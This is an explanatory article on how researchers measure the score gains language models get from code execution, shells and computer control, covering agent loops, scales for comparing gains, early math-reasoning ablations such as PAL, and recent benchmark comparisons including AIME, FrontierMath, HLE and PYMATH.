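# Measured capability gains from giving language models code execution and computer control

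## What does it mean to measure the gain from a tool?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers can use it only for that, as in a plain chat window, or connect it to other software, such as a Python interpreter, a command line, or the screen, keyboard and mouse of a computer. The model's output can then start calculations, change files and operate applications. Researchers use test scores to measure how much better the connected model does at mathematics, software repair, finding security flaws or office work. This gain matters for AI safety because a test of a model that can only write may poorly predict what the same model can do with a computer. How poorly depends on the size of the gain, and "gain" can refer to several quite different numbers.

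### A model that only writes

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%, and spreads the rest over other words. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Models write everything this way, including proofs, programs and sums.

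A text-only system is a language model whose output is text that nothing executes automatically. It can still write a flawless program, which a person can copy into a computer and run.

Suppose a file holds 300 expense claims and somebody wants the total of the travel claims. With a text-only system, the user has to paste all 300 lines into the prompt. The model must then pick out the travel lines and add them up, producing the digits of the total by the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of its answer. Writing out partial sums can help, but no other program checks them. In the terms used in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026), the model has to do both the problem-solving and the computation. Its tool-free baseline is its score on a set of such tasks when it may only write text.

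### The same task with a code interpreter, a shell and a screen

A code interpreter runs the code a model writes, usually Python, in an isolated environment called a sandbox and returns the output. The user now uploads the expense file, and the model writes a few lines of Python that read it, keep the travel rows and add the amounts. If one row has "n/a" where an amount should be, the program stops, the interpreter returns an error message, and the model uses that message to correct the code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes this cycle, in which a model rewrites failing code until it runs. The arithmetic is now reliable, but the model still chooses which rows to add, so the total will be wrong if half the taxi rides are labeled "transport" and the program leaves them out.

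A shell is a command line that lets a model run programs, read and change files and run tests. The user need not upload anything, because the model can list the contents of a folder, print the first lines of the likely file, run a script on it and save the total in a new file. OpenAI's code interpreter executes only Python, while its shell can also run programs in other languages or start a server, according to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026). Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation states that files and settings persist from one command to the next, but that the session cannot open a program that needs a window. Product names do not always follow the distinction between a code interpreter and a shell. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* also runs shell commands and edits files, so a reader who sees "code execution" in a table of results has to look up which of the two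 the model had.

Computer control means operating software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Suppose the claims are in an old accounting program that cannot export them. The model requests a screenshot, clicks at a given position, types "travel" into a filter box, requests another screenshot and reads the total. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists 17 such actions. A model can request several at once, and the software then runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because a later keystroke usually depends on an earlier click. Each extra step adds a chance of error, but as Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* points out, the model can work in applications that nobody built for automation.

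### The agent loop and the scaffold

In all three cases the model itself still only writes. Xu and colleagues are explicit on this point: a model proposes a tool call and cannot execute it. Some other program has to run the call and pass back the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the steps for Codex, OpenAI's software agent:

1. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of the available tools.
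2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If it is a request, the program runs the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no further request.

This cycle, in which a model acts, receives the result and produces its next action, is the agent loop. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues write it as a formula for the code interpreter. At turn t the model draws its text y and its code c from a probability distribution:

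(y_t, c_t) ~ π( · | x, all earlier y, c and o)

Here x is the problem, o is the output the interpreter has returned, and π is the model. A text-only system draws from the same kind of distribution without o. A tool can therefore raise the score only by adding text or images to the model's input or by changing something in the world, such as saving a file.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model: its prompts, tools, memory and agent loop. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long, and OpenAI's hosted shell cuts the middle out of very long outputs. Choices like these determine what the model sees at each step. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" is therefore evaluating the scaffold and the model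 working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a published score reflects both.

### Three comparisons that look alike

A tool gain is the difference in score between a model with a tool and the same model without it, all else equal. Suppose a model repairs 5 of 100 faulty programs when it can only write out its corrections, and 25 when it also has a shell. (These numbers, like all the scores below, are invented.) Its tool gain is 25% minus 5%, or 20 percentage points.

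Now an engineer keeps the model and the shell but improves the scaffold, prompting the model to run tests before every final answer and allowing more steps in the loop. The score rises from 25 to 35. Both runs had the shell, so the 10-point gain measures the change of scaffold. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. This gap can be large, and Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* even treats a model in a new scaffold as a different system.

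Then the developer releases a newer model, which repairs 50 programs in the original scaffold. A chart of successive models on this benchmark shows a rise from 25 to 50, but it can't show how much the shell contributed, because both models had one. Measuring the newer model's gain from the shell also requires its score without tools, which could vary widely without changing the chart. If the model repairs 30 programs by writing alone, its tool gain is still 20 points. If it repairs 48, the gain has shrunk to 2.

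Only a comparison of the same model with and without the tool measures a tool gain, and even then it is hard to keep everything else equal. For instance, a loop gives the model repeated attempts. If a text-only system has a 5% chance of solving each task and makes five independent attempts, at least one will succeed about 23% of the time, with no tool involved. Anthropic calls this measure pass@k, the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. The increase from 5% to 23% could be mistaken for most of the 20-point gain above. The tool may still contribute, since a shell that runs the tests can show which attempt works, while a text-only system has to guess. To separate these contributions, researchers use an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much the result depended on it. For example, they might keep the five attempts and remove the shell.

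A model's training also affects the measured gain. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models from GPT-5.2 onward to propose shell commands, and that the shell tool works only with models trained this way. A small gain in an older model might therefore reflect a lack of training with the tool rather than how much the tool could contribute. Tools also come in bundles. Anthropic's example request for computer control includes a shell and a text editor, which its models typically use alongside the mouse and keyboard, so a score from that setup reflects all three tools.

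Some tasks have no fair baseline. Anthropic distinguishes what a model writes from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the attempt. A model may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database. A text-only system cannot put it there, so it always scores zero, and the "gain" from the tool equals the whole score. That gain shows that the task needs a tool, but it does not measure how much better the model became. Software repair avoids this problem when the prompt contains the relevant code, because an evaluator can apply a correction that the model has written as text.

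### The same gain on four scales

Even in a clean comparison, the size of the gain depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a tool raises one model's score from 5% to 25% on a hard set of tasks, and another model's from 90% to 95% on an easy set. The first model gains more in percentage points (20 versus 5) and in the ratio of new score to old (5 versus 1.06). But the second model has the larger reduction in failures, which fall by half, from 10 to 5 per 100 tasks, while the first model's fall by 21%, from 95 to 75.

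The odds ratio accounts for both successes and failures. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a 5% success rate gives odds of 5/95, or about 0.053, and 25% gives 25/75, or about 0.333. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 6.3. For the easy set, the odds rise from 90/10 to 95/5, or from 9 to 19, so the ratio is about 2.1.

| Scale | From 5% to 25% | From 90% to 95% |
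|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 5 | 1.06 |
| Reduction in failures | 21% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The tool helped the first model more on three of these scales and the second model more on the fourth, which is based on failures. None of the four is correct in general, and the choice should depend on what someone wants to know.

Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more tasks will get done. An office with 1,000 tasks will complete 200 more in the first case and 50 more in the second. The ratio of success rates is useful for someone who can try many times and keep only the successes, such as a person searching code for a security flaw. In the first case, the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from 20 at a 5% success rate to four at 25%. In the second case, it hardly changes.

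The reduction in failures matters most to people who rely on a system without checking every result, or who bear the consequences of each mistake. Suppose a job consists of ten steps that must all succeed. At 90% per step, the whole job succeeds about 35% of the time; at 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A five-point gain near the top of the scale can therefore determine whether a system is fit for unsupervised use. A system that succeeds on 25% of steps will almost never finish a ten-step job, even if its success rate has risen fivefold.

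The odds ratio is the most useful of the four for comparing gains from different baselines, since it leaves room for improvement at both low and high baselines. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% equals its mirror image, a rise from 5% to 10%. If a tool also multiplied the second model's odds by 6.3, the model's score would rise from 90% to about 98%. However, few people have a feel for odds. Readers easily take a ratio of 6.3 to mean that success has become 6.3 times as likely, when in the example it is five times as likely. The odds ratio also breaks down when either score is exactly 0% or 100%.

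### Gaps near the maximum

A model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points from any tool. A gain that looks small because both scores are near the maximum is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy tasks with or without a tool, and never solves the other 10 by writing alone. If the tool lets it solve five of those ten, the gain is 5 points over the whole set but 50 points over those ten tasks. A useful tool may also show no gain on a set so hard that the model scores zero with or without it.

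Moving to another scale makes the gap look bigger, but it adds no information about harder tasks that the test never contained. The calculation also becomes fragile, because a model's output varies from run to run. On a set of 20 tasks, the rise from 90% to 95% is one task, which might fail on the next attempt. Some tasks may also be impossible because of a mistake in the test itself. Anthropic warns that when a current leading model never solves a task over many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. If five of 100 tasks are broken, the real maximum is 95%, and a tool that raises the score from 90% to 95% has removed every failure it could.

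For the same reason, Anthropic advises developers to start a capability test with tasks the system struggles with, so that the pass rate is low. Once the pass rate is high, the tasks can still show whether something has broken, but the score has little room to rise. Measuring the gain from a tool therefore means choosing tasks that the model often fails without it, and replacing them as models improve. An evaluator can manipulate this choice, because keeping only the tasks that a text-only system fails will make almost any tool look impressive. If evaluators report the scores with and without the tool, the number of tasks and how they chose them, readers can calculate the gain on whichever scale suits their question.

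## Why did running code help early language models to reason?

Much of the early evidence on code interpreters comes from experiments on school mathematics between 2022 and 2024. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The experiments are still useful because their set-ups were simple enough to separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it.

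At that time, the standard way to get a model to reason was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few solved problems with their steps in words, and the model then writes steps of its own before its answer. In direct prompting, the examples contain only questions and answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with 1,319 test questions, Codex solved 19.7% with direct prompting and 65.6% with chain of thought. (In 2022 Codex was an OpenAI language model for code, not the software agent that now has the name.) The model runs no code in chain-of-thought prompting, so this score serves as the tool-free baseline.

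### One word problem, worked twice

Asked what a customer pays for a bag marked at $140 with a 5% discount, Codex reasoned in words that the customer pays 95% of the price and correctly calculated this as $133. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) then changed the price to $3,921,772.0722. Codex wrote the same steps but answered $3,730,654.0682, nearly $5,000 more than the correct figure of about $3,725,683.

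With a code interpreter, the model would write a short program instead:

```python
marked_price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
answer = marked_price * (1 - discount)
```

Python runs these lines and returns 3725683.46859. The model still had to work out that a 5% discount means paying 95% and copy the price correctly, but it produced none of the digits of the result. For the $140 bag, only the first line changes.

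### PAL and Program of Thoughts

PAL stands for "program-aided language models". Gao and colleagues rewrote the solved examples from earlier chain-of-thought prompts, where these existed, as Python programs with descriptive variable names such as `money_left`, and left out the final answers. Given a new question, the model writes a program in the same style, the interpreter runs it once, and the output is the answer. The model never receives the output, so there is no agent loop. Gao and colleagues mention that one could run the program piece by piece and feed the results back, but they chose the simpler design.

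They compared PAL with chain of thought using the same Codex model:

| Task | Chain of thought | PAL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 |
| Colored objects | 86.3% | 95.1% | 8.8 |
| Penguins | 79.2% | 93.3% | 14.1 |
| Dates | 64.8% | 76.2% | 11.4 |
| Object counting | 73.0% | 96.7% | 23.7 |
| Repeat copy | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 |

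Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. About half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8, which a model can add with little risk of error. The gain from running code grew from 6 points on GSM8K to 38 on GSM-Hard, and the odds ratio grew from about 1.3 to 5.3. To find out whether the large numbers had confused the model's reasoning, the researchers compared 25 chains of thought across both versions, and in 16 of them the wording was nearly identical. Using large numbers in the solved examples too raised chain-of-thought accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

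The 38 points probably overstate the advantage somewhat. The researchers got most of the answers to the new questions by taking PAL programs that had solved the original questions, putting in the new numbers and running them again. A flawed program that had reached the original answer by luck would therefore add a wrong answer to the key. They checked 25 of the reused programs by hand and found no errors, so a large distortion is unlikely. Some of the new questions also make no sense. One describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. PAL's score fell by 11 points on GSM-Hard, and since Python multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones, that loss must come from the programs or the answer key.

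The last five tasks in the table, all well suited to a program, come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them. The questions ask, for example, which object stands to the right of the stress ball in a row, how many penguins in a table are under eight years old, or how many items in a list are vegetables. Repeat copy, which asks for a word a certain number of times with some variation, has only 32 questions, so its 21.8-point gain amounts to seven questions.

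Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the same idea at nearly the same time. On GSM8K their method raised Codex from 63.1% to 71.6%. The gains were larger on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with numbers often in the millions, where the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. The comparison there was generous to chain of thought, because the researchers accepted its answers if they were within 0.1% of the right one. With GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, the gain was 5 points on GSM8K (92.0% to 97.2%) and 16 on FinQA (58.2% to 74.0%). The smaller gain on GSM8K reflects a ceiling effect. (How far better models have since closed such gaps on harder mathematics is a separate question.)

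Chen and colleagues also tested two alternatives to the interpreter. A calculator that corrected the arithmetic in a finished chain of thought raised GSM8K accuracy by only 2.3 points, against 8.5 for the full program, partly because it missed many of the errors. The other alternative was voting, where the model answers each question 40 times and the most common answer is used. Voting raised chain of thought to 78.0% on GSM8K and the program method to 80.0%, which shrank the interpreter's advantage to 2 points. On FinQA, voting did little, and the advantage stayed at about 24 points. Voting can correct occasional slips, since the model is unlikely to make the same one each time, but it can't help much when nearly every attempt gets a long multiplication wrong.

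### Writing code without running it

Gao and colleagues tested whether writing a program helps simply because it forces a model to be orderly. They kept the Python prompt but had the model write the answer itself after the program, instead of running the code. The score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% for direct answers.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, ran a fuller version of this ablation. They used a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and each prompt contained three solved GSM8K problems:

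| Method on GSM8K | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% |
| Chain of thought | 63% |
| Code, and Python runs it | 71% |
| Code, and the model writes out the value of each variable as it goes | 45% |
| Code, and the model writes only the final answer | 22% |

Running the program scores 49 points higher than having the model guess its output, and 26 points higher than having the model trace the variables line by line. The gain from Python over the best text-only method is 8 points, because someone without an interpreter would use ordinary chain of thought, which scores 63%, well above both guessing and tracing. The ablation shows that writing the solution as a program doesn't help by itself on these problems, and that a model of that period could plan a calculation far better than it could carry one out. When Li and colleagues replaced the three examples with problems of other kinds, all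 the scores fell, but their order hardly changed. Python scored 60%, chain of thought 55%, tracing 41% and guessing 16%.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) supports the same reading with a different design. The researchers had a model work from a plan for solving the problem and varied how the plan was carried out. Answering directly from the plan gave little of the benefit. Carrying out the plan in words did much better, and handing it to a symbolic solver, a program that computes the result by fixed rules, did better still in most settings. The researchers concluded that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers.

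Many tasks can't be solved by running a program alone. Across all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, Li and colleagues found that code run only by Python scored 48%, against 72% for chain of thought. Python was ahead on the algorithmic tasks, 80% to 71%, but scored 18% against 74% on the language tasks. Nobody can write a reliable Python function that detects sarcasm, for example, and the researchers counted code that would not run as a failure. Their own method, Chain of Code, scored 84% by letting Python run every line it can and having the model supply the results of the others. If a line calls a function `is_sarcastic` that doesn't exist, the model judges the sentence and the program continues with that judgment. PAL's large gains on BIG-Bench Hard therefore hold for the kind of task that Gao and colleagues selected, but would not have held for the whole collection.

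### What the interpreter contributes

Running code helped most obviously by making arithmetic exact. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time. A loop of a few lines does all fifty without error. Python can also call libraries that solve equations, which early models could rarely do in words. When Chen and colleagues sorted the questions in AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, by type, the program method improved most over chain of thought on equations, repeated steps, symbolic manipulation and counting arrangements. The two methods performed about the same on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry, presumably because the arithmetic in those questions was easy enough to do in text.

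An interpreter also stores the current value of every variable. In a chain of thought, the only record is the text so far, and the model has to find the right value in it at each step. One BIG-Bench Hard task asks who holds which object after a series of swaps. Text-davinci-003 scored 24% when it wrote code and guessed the final answer, 71% when it also wrote out the variables after each line, and 96% when Python kept track of them. Gao and colleagues noticed that a chain of thought refers to the rightmost of several objects as "the fifth item" in one question and "the third item" in another, so the model has to count each time, while the program always uses `objects[-1]`, whatever the length of the list.

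Finally, running code exposes some errors. A wrong sum in a paragraph looks like a right one, but a faulty program may stop with an error message, as in the expense example. In PAL, the message only showed researchers that the attempt had failed. Li and colleagues later passed the output or the error back to GPT-4, without solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 82% on BIG-Bench Hard, against 78% for chain of thought. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 56% with both methods.

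Many errors go undetected when the code runs, however, like the mislabeled taxi rides in that example. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions from TATQA, another financial dataset. The model had put a wrong value into a variable in 47% of them, used the wrong logic for the calculation in 33%, and made both errors in 15%. Python could not catch either kind of error. The remaining 5% were correct answers that the answer key had wrong.

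This also explains why the way a model writes its code matters even when the program would compute the same result. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names with single letters, the GSM8K score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the chain-of-thought score. Adding comments that explained each letter brought it back to 69.0%. When the whole program was written as one expression, the score was 47.8%. Chen and colleagues found losses of similar size. Descriptive names and separate steps help the model while it writes the code, by keeping each number tied to what it stands for in the question. The model also has to be able to program. An older model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with chain of thought and only 8.6% with PAL.

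### A 2026 study of effective code reasoning

By 2026 models usually ran their code within an agent loop. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues studied what good reasoning looks like in that setting. They looked at what models do around the code, such as checking an intermediate result or giving up on a failed approach, whereas the 2022 ablations varied the code's style.

Qwen3-8B scored 66.5% on SymBench, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks, while two other open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 36.2% and 10.3%. Another language model judged which behaviors appeared in the responses. Qwen3-8B checked its work, divided the problem into subgoals and reasoned backward from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It backtracked in 44%, against 9% and 7% for the other two. All three models often split problems into subgoals, so that habit does not distinguish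 the strong model from the weak ones. The models differ in much besides their habits, so the comparison cannot show that the habits caused the better scores.

The training experiment is better evidence. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite about 2,000 worked solutions to display these behaviors, and kept the 1,915 whose answers were still right. They trained models on either the original or the rewritten solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with a live interpreter. On three sets of mathematics problems, the rewritten solutions raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 44.7% to 49.5%, and that of its code-specialized version from 51.6% to 52.8%. They lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B from 74.0% to 65.6%.

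That drop is larger than either gain, even though the trained model did show the intended behaviors. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the new training conflicted with the extensive training Qwen3-8B had already received, since the base version, without that earlier training, improved by about 3 points after the supervised stage. Checking and revising therefore seem to help models that rarely do either, but a model that already does both can get worse when trained to imitate a different way of doing them.

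## Is the gap between models with and without tools closing in mathematics?

By 2025 the strongest models solved nearly all the grade-school word problems on which PAL had shown its gains, so developers turned to harder tests. The most common was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer. The gap has closed on the 2025 AIME, because the best models now solve every problem without tools. There is less evidence on harder mathematics. One controlled study found a large gain from Python for two of seven models, and published comparisons of many of the newest models include only scores with tools.

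### Pairs of scores for the same model

The table covers AIME and two harder tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). FrontierMath is a set of expert-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, in four tiers of difficulty. HLE has 2,500 questions from specialists in hundreds of disciplines, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* from There's AI For That, so mathematics is only part of it. A dash marks a score missing from the sources named below.

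| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Which tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | Unspecified | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | Unspecified | 6.8 |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | – | 97.9% | Unspecified | – |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | – | 98.7% | Unspecified | – |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5 | 94.6% | – | – | – |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100.0% | Code execution | 5.0 |
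| AIME 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 100% | – | – | – |
| FrontierMath (2025) | o3 | – | 15.8% | Python only | – |
| FrontierMath (2025) | o4-mini | – | 15.4% | Python only | – |
| FrontierMath (2025) | GPT-5 | – | 26.3% | Python only | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2026 version) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6%, if tools were on | Unspecified | – |
| HLE | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | Unclear, may include web search | 10.4 |
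| HLE | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9%, if tools were off | 54.7% | Unclear, may include web search | 7.8 |
| HLE | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% | Unclear, may include web search | – |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% | Unclear, may include web search | – |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | Unclear, may include web search | – |

The tool-free AIME scores for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and the scores with tools come from OpenAI's charts for gpt-oss, its pair of freely downloadable models. Since these are separate documents, the runs may differ in more than the tools. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports the scores for GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's scores with and without tools come from a single Google DeepMind table.

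Some published comparisons of scores with and without tools use two different models. The software company Runbear listed 100% for GPT-5 Pro next to 94.6% for GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 math exam. GPT-5 Pro had Python, as The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam* notes, but it also reasons for longer than GPT-5. The 5.4-point difference therefore cannot be credited to Python alone.

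### Why the gap closed on AIME

The gains on AIME are small in percentage points. The test has 30 problems, so o3's gain of 9.5 points is about three problems and o4-mini's gain of 6.8 is about two. The gains look much larger when measured by failures removed or by odds ratio. The tools removed 86% of o3's failures and 93% of o4-mini's, and o4-mini's odds ratio is 15.7, about three times the 5.3 that PAL achieved on GSM-Hard. But o4-mini's ratio depends on a few answers. If it had scored 98.5% with tools instead of 99.5%, the ratio would fall to 5.2.

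As models' scores without tools rose, tools had less room to improve them. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first, scored 46.4% on AIME 2025 without tools. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 scored 88.9% and 94.6%, and GPT-5.2 reached 100% at the end of 2025.

The reasoning models got there mostly by calculating more, and more reliably, in text. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a study of xAI's leading model of 2025, shows how on Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME. The problem rotates the parabola y = x² – 4 by 60° around the origin and asks where the original and the rotated curve meet in the fourth quadrant. A clever student notices that, because the parabola is symmetric, this rotation has the same effect as a reflection in a certain line. The two curves must meet on that line, which leaves only a quadratic equation, x² + √3x – 4 = 0. Language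 models instead apply the rotation formula, substitute one equation into the other and solve what results:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ – 25x² – 6√3x + 40 = 0

By mid-2025 all the leading models solved the problem reliably. Epoch looked at 105 problems from AIME and two similar competitions and found only four that no model had ever solved. In the early experiments the interpreter helped mainly by calculating exactly, and the models no longer need that help on problems of this size.

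Later models may also have been trained on these problems. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, now lists AIME 2025 among its legacy evaluations.

### Competitions meant for pencil and paper

Epoch also objects to running AIME with tools at all. When xAI released Grok 4, it reported higher scores with Python on AIME and on HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT. Epoch advised readers to disregard them, because the organisers of both competitions write problems to be solved by hand and don't intend them to stay hard for someone who can program. (xAI had paid for the study, though Epoch kept editorial control.)

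Epoch's example is Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME. It asks how many ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶ = 729, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. With Python the answer takes a few lines:

```python
from collections import Counter
n = range(1, 3**6 + 1)
cubes = Counter(c**3 % 3**7 for c in n)
total = sum(cubes[-(a**3 + b**3) % 3**7] for a in n for b in n)
```

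The program records the remainder when each cube is divided by 2,187. It then counts the values of c that complete each of the 531,441 pairs of a and b. The total is 885,735.

A student working by hand has to find some structure, such as the fact that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The sum of three cubes can therefore be a multiple of 9 only if exactly one of the numbers is a multiple of 3, or if all three are. If exactly one is, there are 3 choices for its position, 243 for its value and 486 for one of the other numbers, after which exactly one value of the last number works. That gives 354,294 triples. If all three are, the problem reduces to a smaller version of itself and gives 531,441. Anyone who can write the program can skip all of this, including the hard step of proving that exactly one last value works.

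Epoch used Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME to show how much of the work a script can do, and no model had solved the problem when Epoch published its study. GPT-5.2 has since earned a perfect score on the exam without tools, so it must have solved Problem 15 without running code.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) similarly warns that AIME results with tools "should not be compared directly" to those of models without them. Epoch is right that a score with Python is weak evidence of a model's skill at competition mathematics, and that comparing it with the score of a model that had no tools is unfair. The objection is weaker when measuring the gain from tools, because that compares a model only with itself. AIME is still a poor guide to the gain in mathematics generally, since it has only 30 problems a year and a few that can be solved by brute force can account for most of the difference.

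### Harder tests, often without a baseline

FrontierMath would be a better test of whether the gap is closing, because the models of 2025 still had plenty of room to improve on it. GPT-5 solved 26.3% of the problems with Python as its only tool, but OpenAI's table has no matching score without tools, so it doesn't show how much Python contributed.

Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) on Tier 4, the hardest tier, where the previous best was 19%. Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because requests through its own scaffold kept timing out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists scores on a revised version of Tier 4 of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus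 5.

These rises compare different models, and OpenAI's 2026 table does not indicate whether the models could run code, so Astra's 97.6% does not show whether the gap has closed. If Astra had no tools, then a model without tools can now score near the maximum on research-style problems too, and Python can add almost nothing on this set. If Astra had Python, its score without tools could be anywhere below 97.6%.

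Two models have pairs of HLE scores that allow a loose comparison. GPT-5 scored 24.8% without tools in OpenAI's own test and averaged 35.2% over three runs in Wizwand's *Autonomous Agent Problem Solving on Humanity's Last Exam*, a ranking of agent systems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.7% with tools according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, and 46.9% according to There's An AI For That, which doesn't state the conditions. Gains of 8 to 10 points are plausible, but sources can report different scores for the same model under the same condition. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% with tools in OpenAI's table and 64.5% on AI Stats.

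A bigger problem is that the label "with tools" does not always specify which tools the model had. In 2025 OpenAI specified "python tool only" for FrontierMath, but its 2026 table has just "w/ tools" for HLE. If the model could search the web, some of the gain comes from finding facts, which helps on an exam that covers hundreds of disciplines but has little to do with whether running code helps with mathematics. The latest launch figures for HLE also lack a baseline without tools. OpenAI's September table has only scores with tools, and Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), is also with tools.

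### PYMATH, a controlled comparison

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), a paper from Megagon Labs, provides the best direct evidence on harder mathematics. It reports results for seven models on the same problems, with and without a code interpreter. Each model had its developer's own interpreter and chose when to use it.

PYMATH is meant to contain math problems where Python helps but isn't enough on its own. The researchers collected 3,472 competition problems from four sources, including AIME 2024 and 2025 and several olympiad collections, and had GPT-5 label whether code would be useful for each one and whether code alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems for which code was labeled useful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them for evaluation. Two of the researchers independently checked the labels on 40 random questions. Both agreed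 with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the questions it had put in the target category, so perhaps a quarter of the set doesn't quite fit the description.

The last column below gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the reasoning in the solution written with tools.

| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter | Difference in points | Judge preferred tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | –1.3 | 41.4% |
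| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 2.4 | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 19.3 | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 4.4 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 0.8 | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 0.3 | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 12.5 | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 5.5 | 47.6% |

The average gain of 5.5 points is not typical of any of these models. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained 19.3 and 12.5 points, while the other five gained 1.3 on average. With 1,000 problems, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

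With tools, o4-mini gains nearly three times as many points on PYMATH as on AIME, where it had little room to improve. Its odds ratio is lower on PYMATH, however, at 2.2 against 15.7 on AIME. This is expected, because PYMATH's filter removes the problems that a script can solve outright.

GPT-5 still failed 28% of the problems with the interpreter, so a ceiling effect does not explain its small gain. Most of those failures must have had some cause that running code does not fix. Stronger models do not always gain less than weaker ones. o4-mini was already good at calculation, with 92.7% on AIME, and it gained the most, while the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini gained nothing. How often a model runs code does not determine its gain either. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran code more often than the models that don't reason at length, but its score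 barely moved.

### Right answers with weaker arguments

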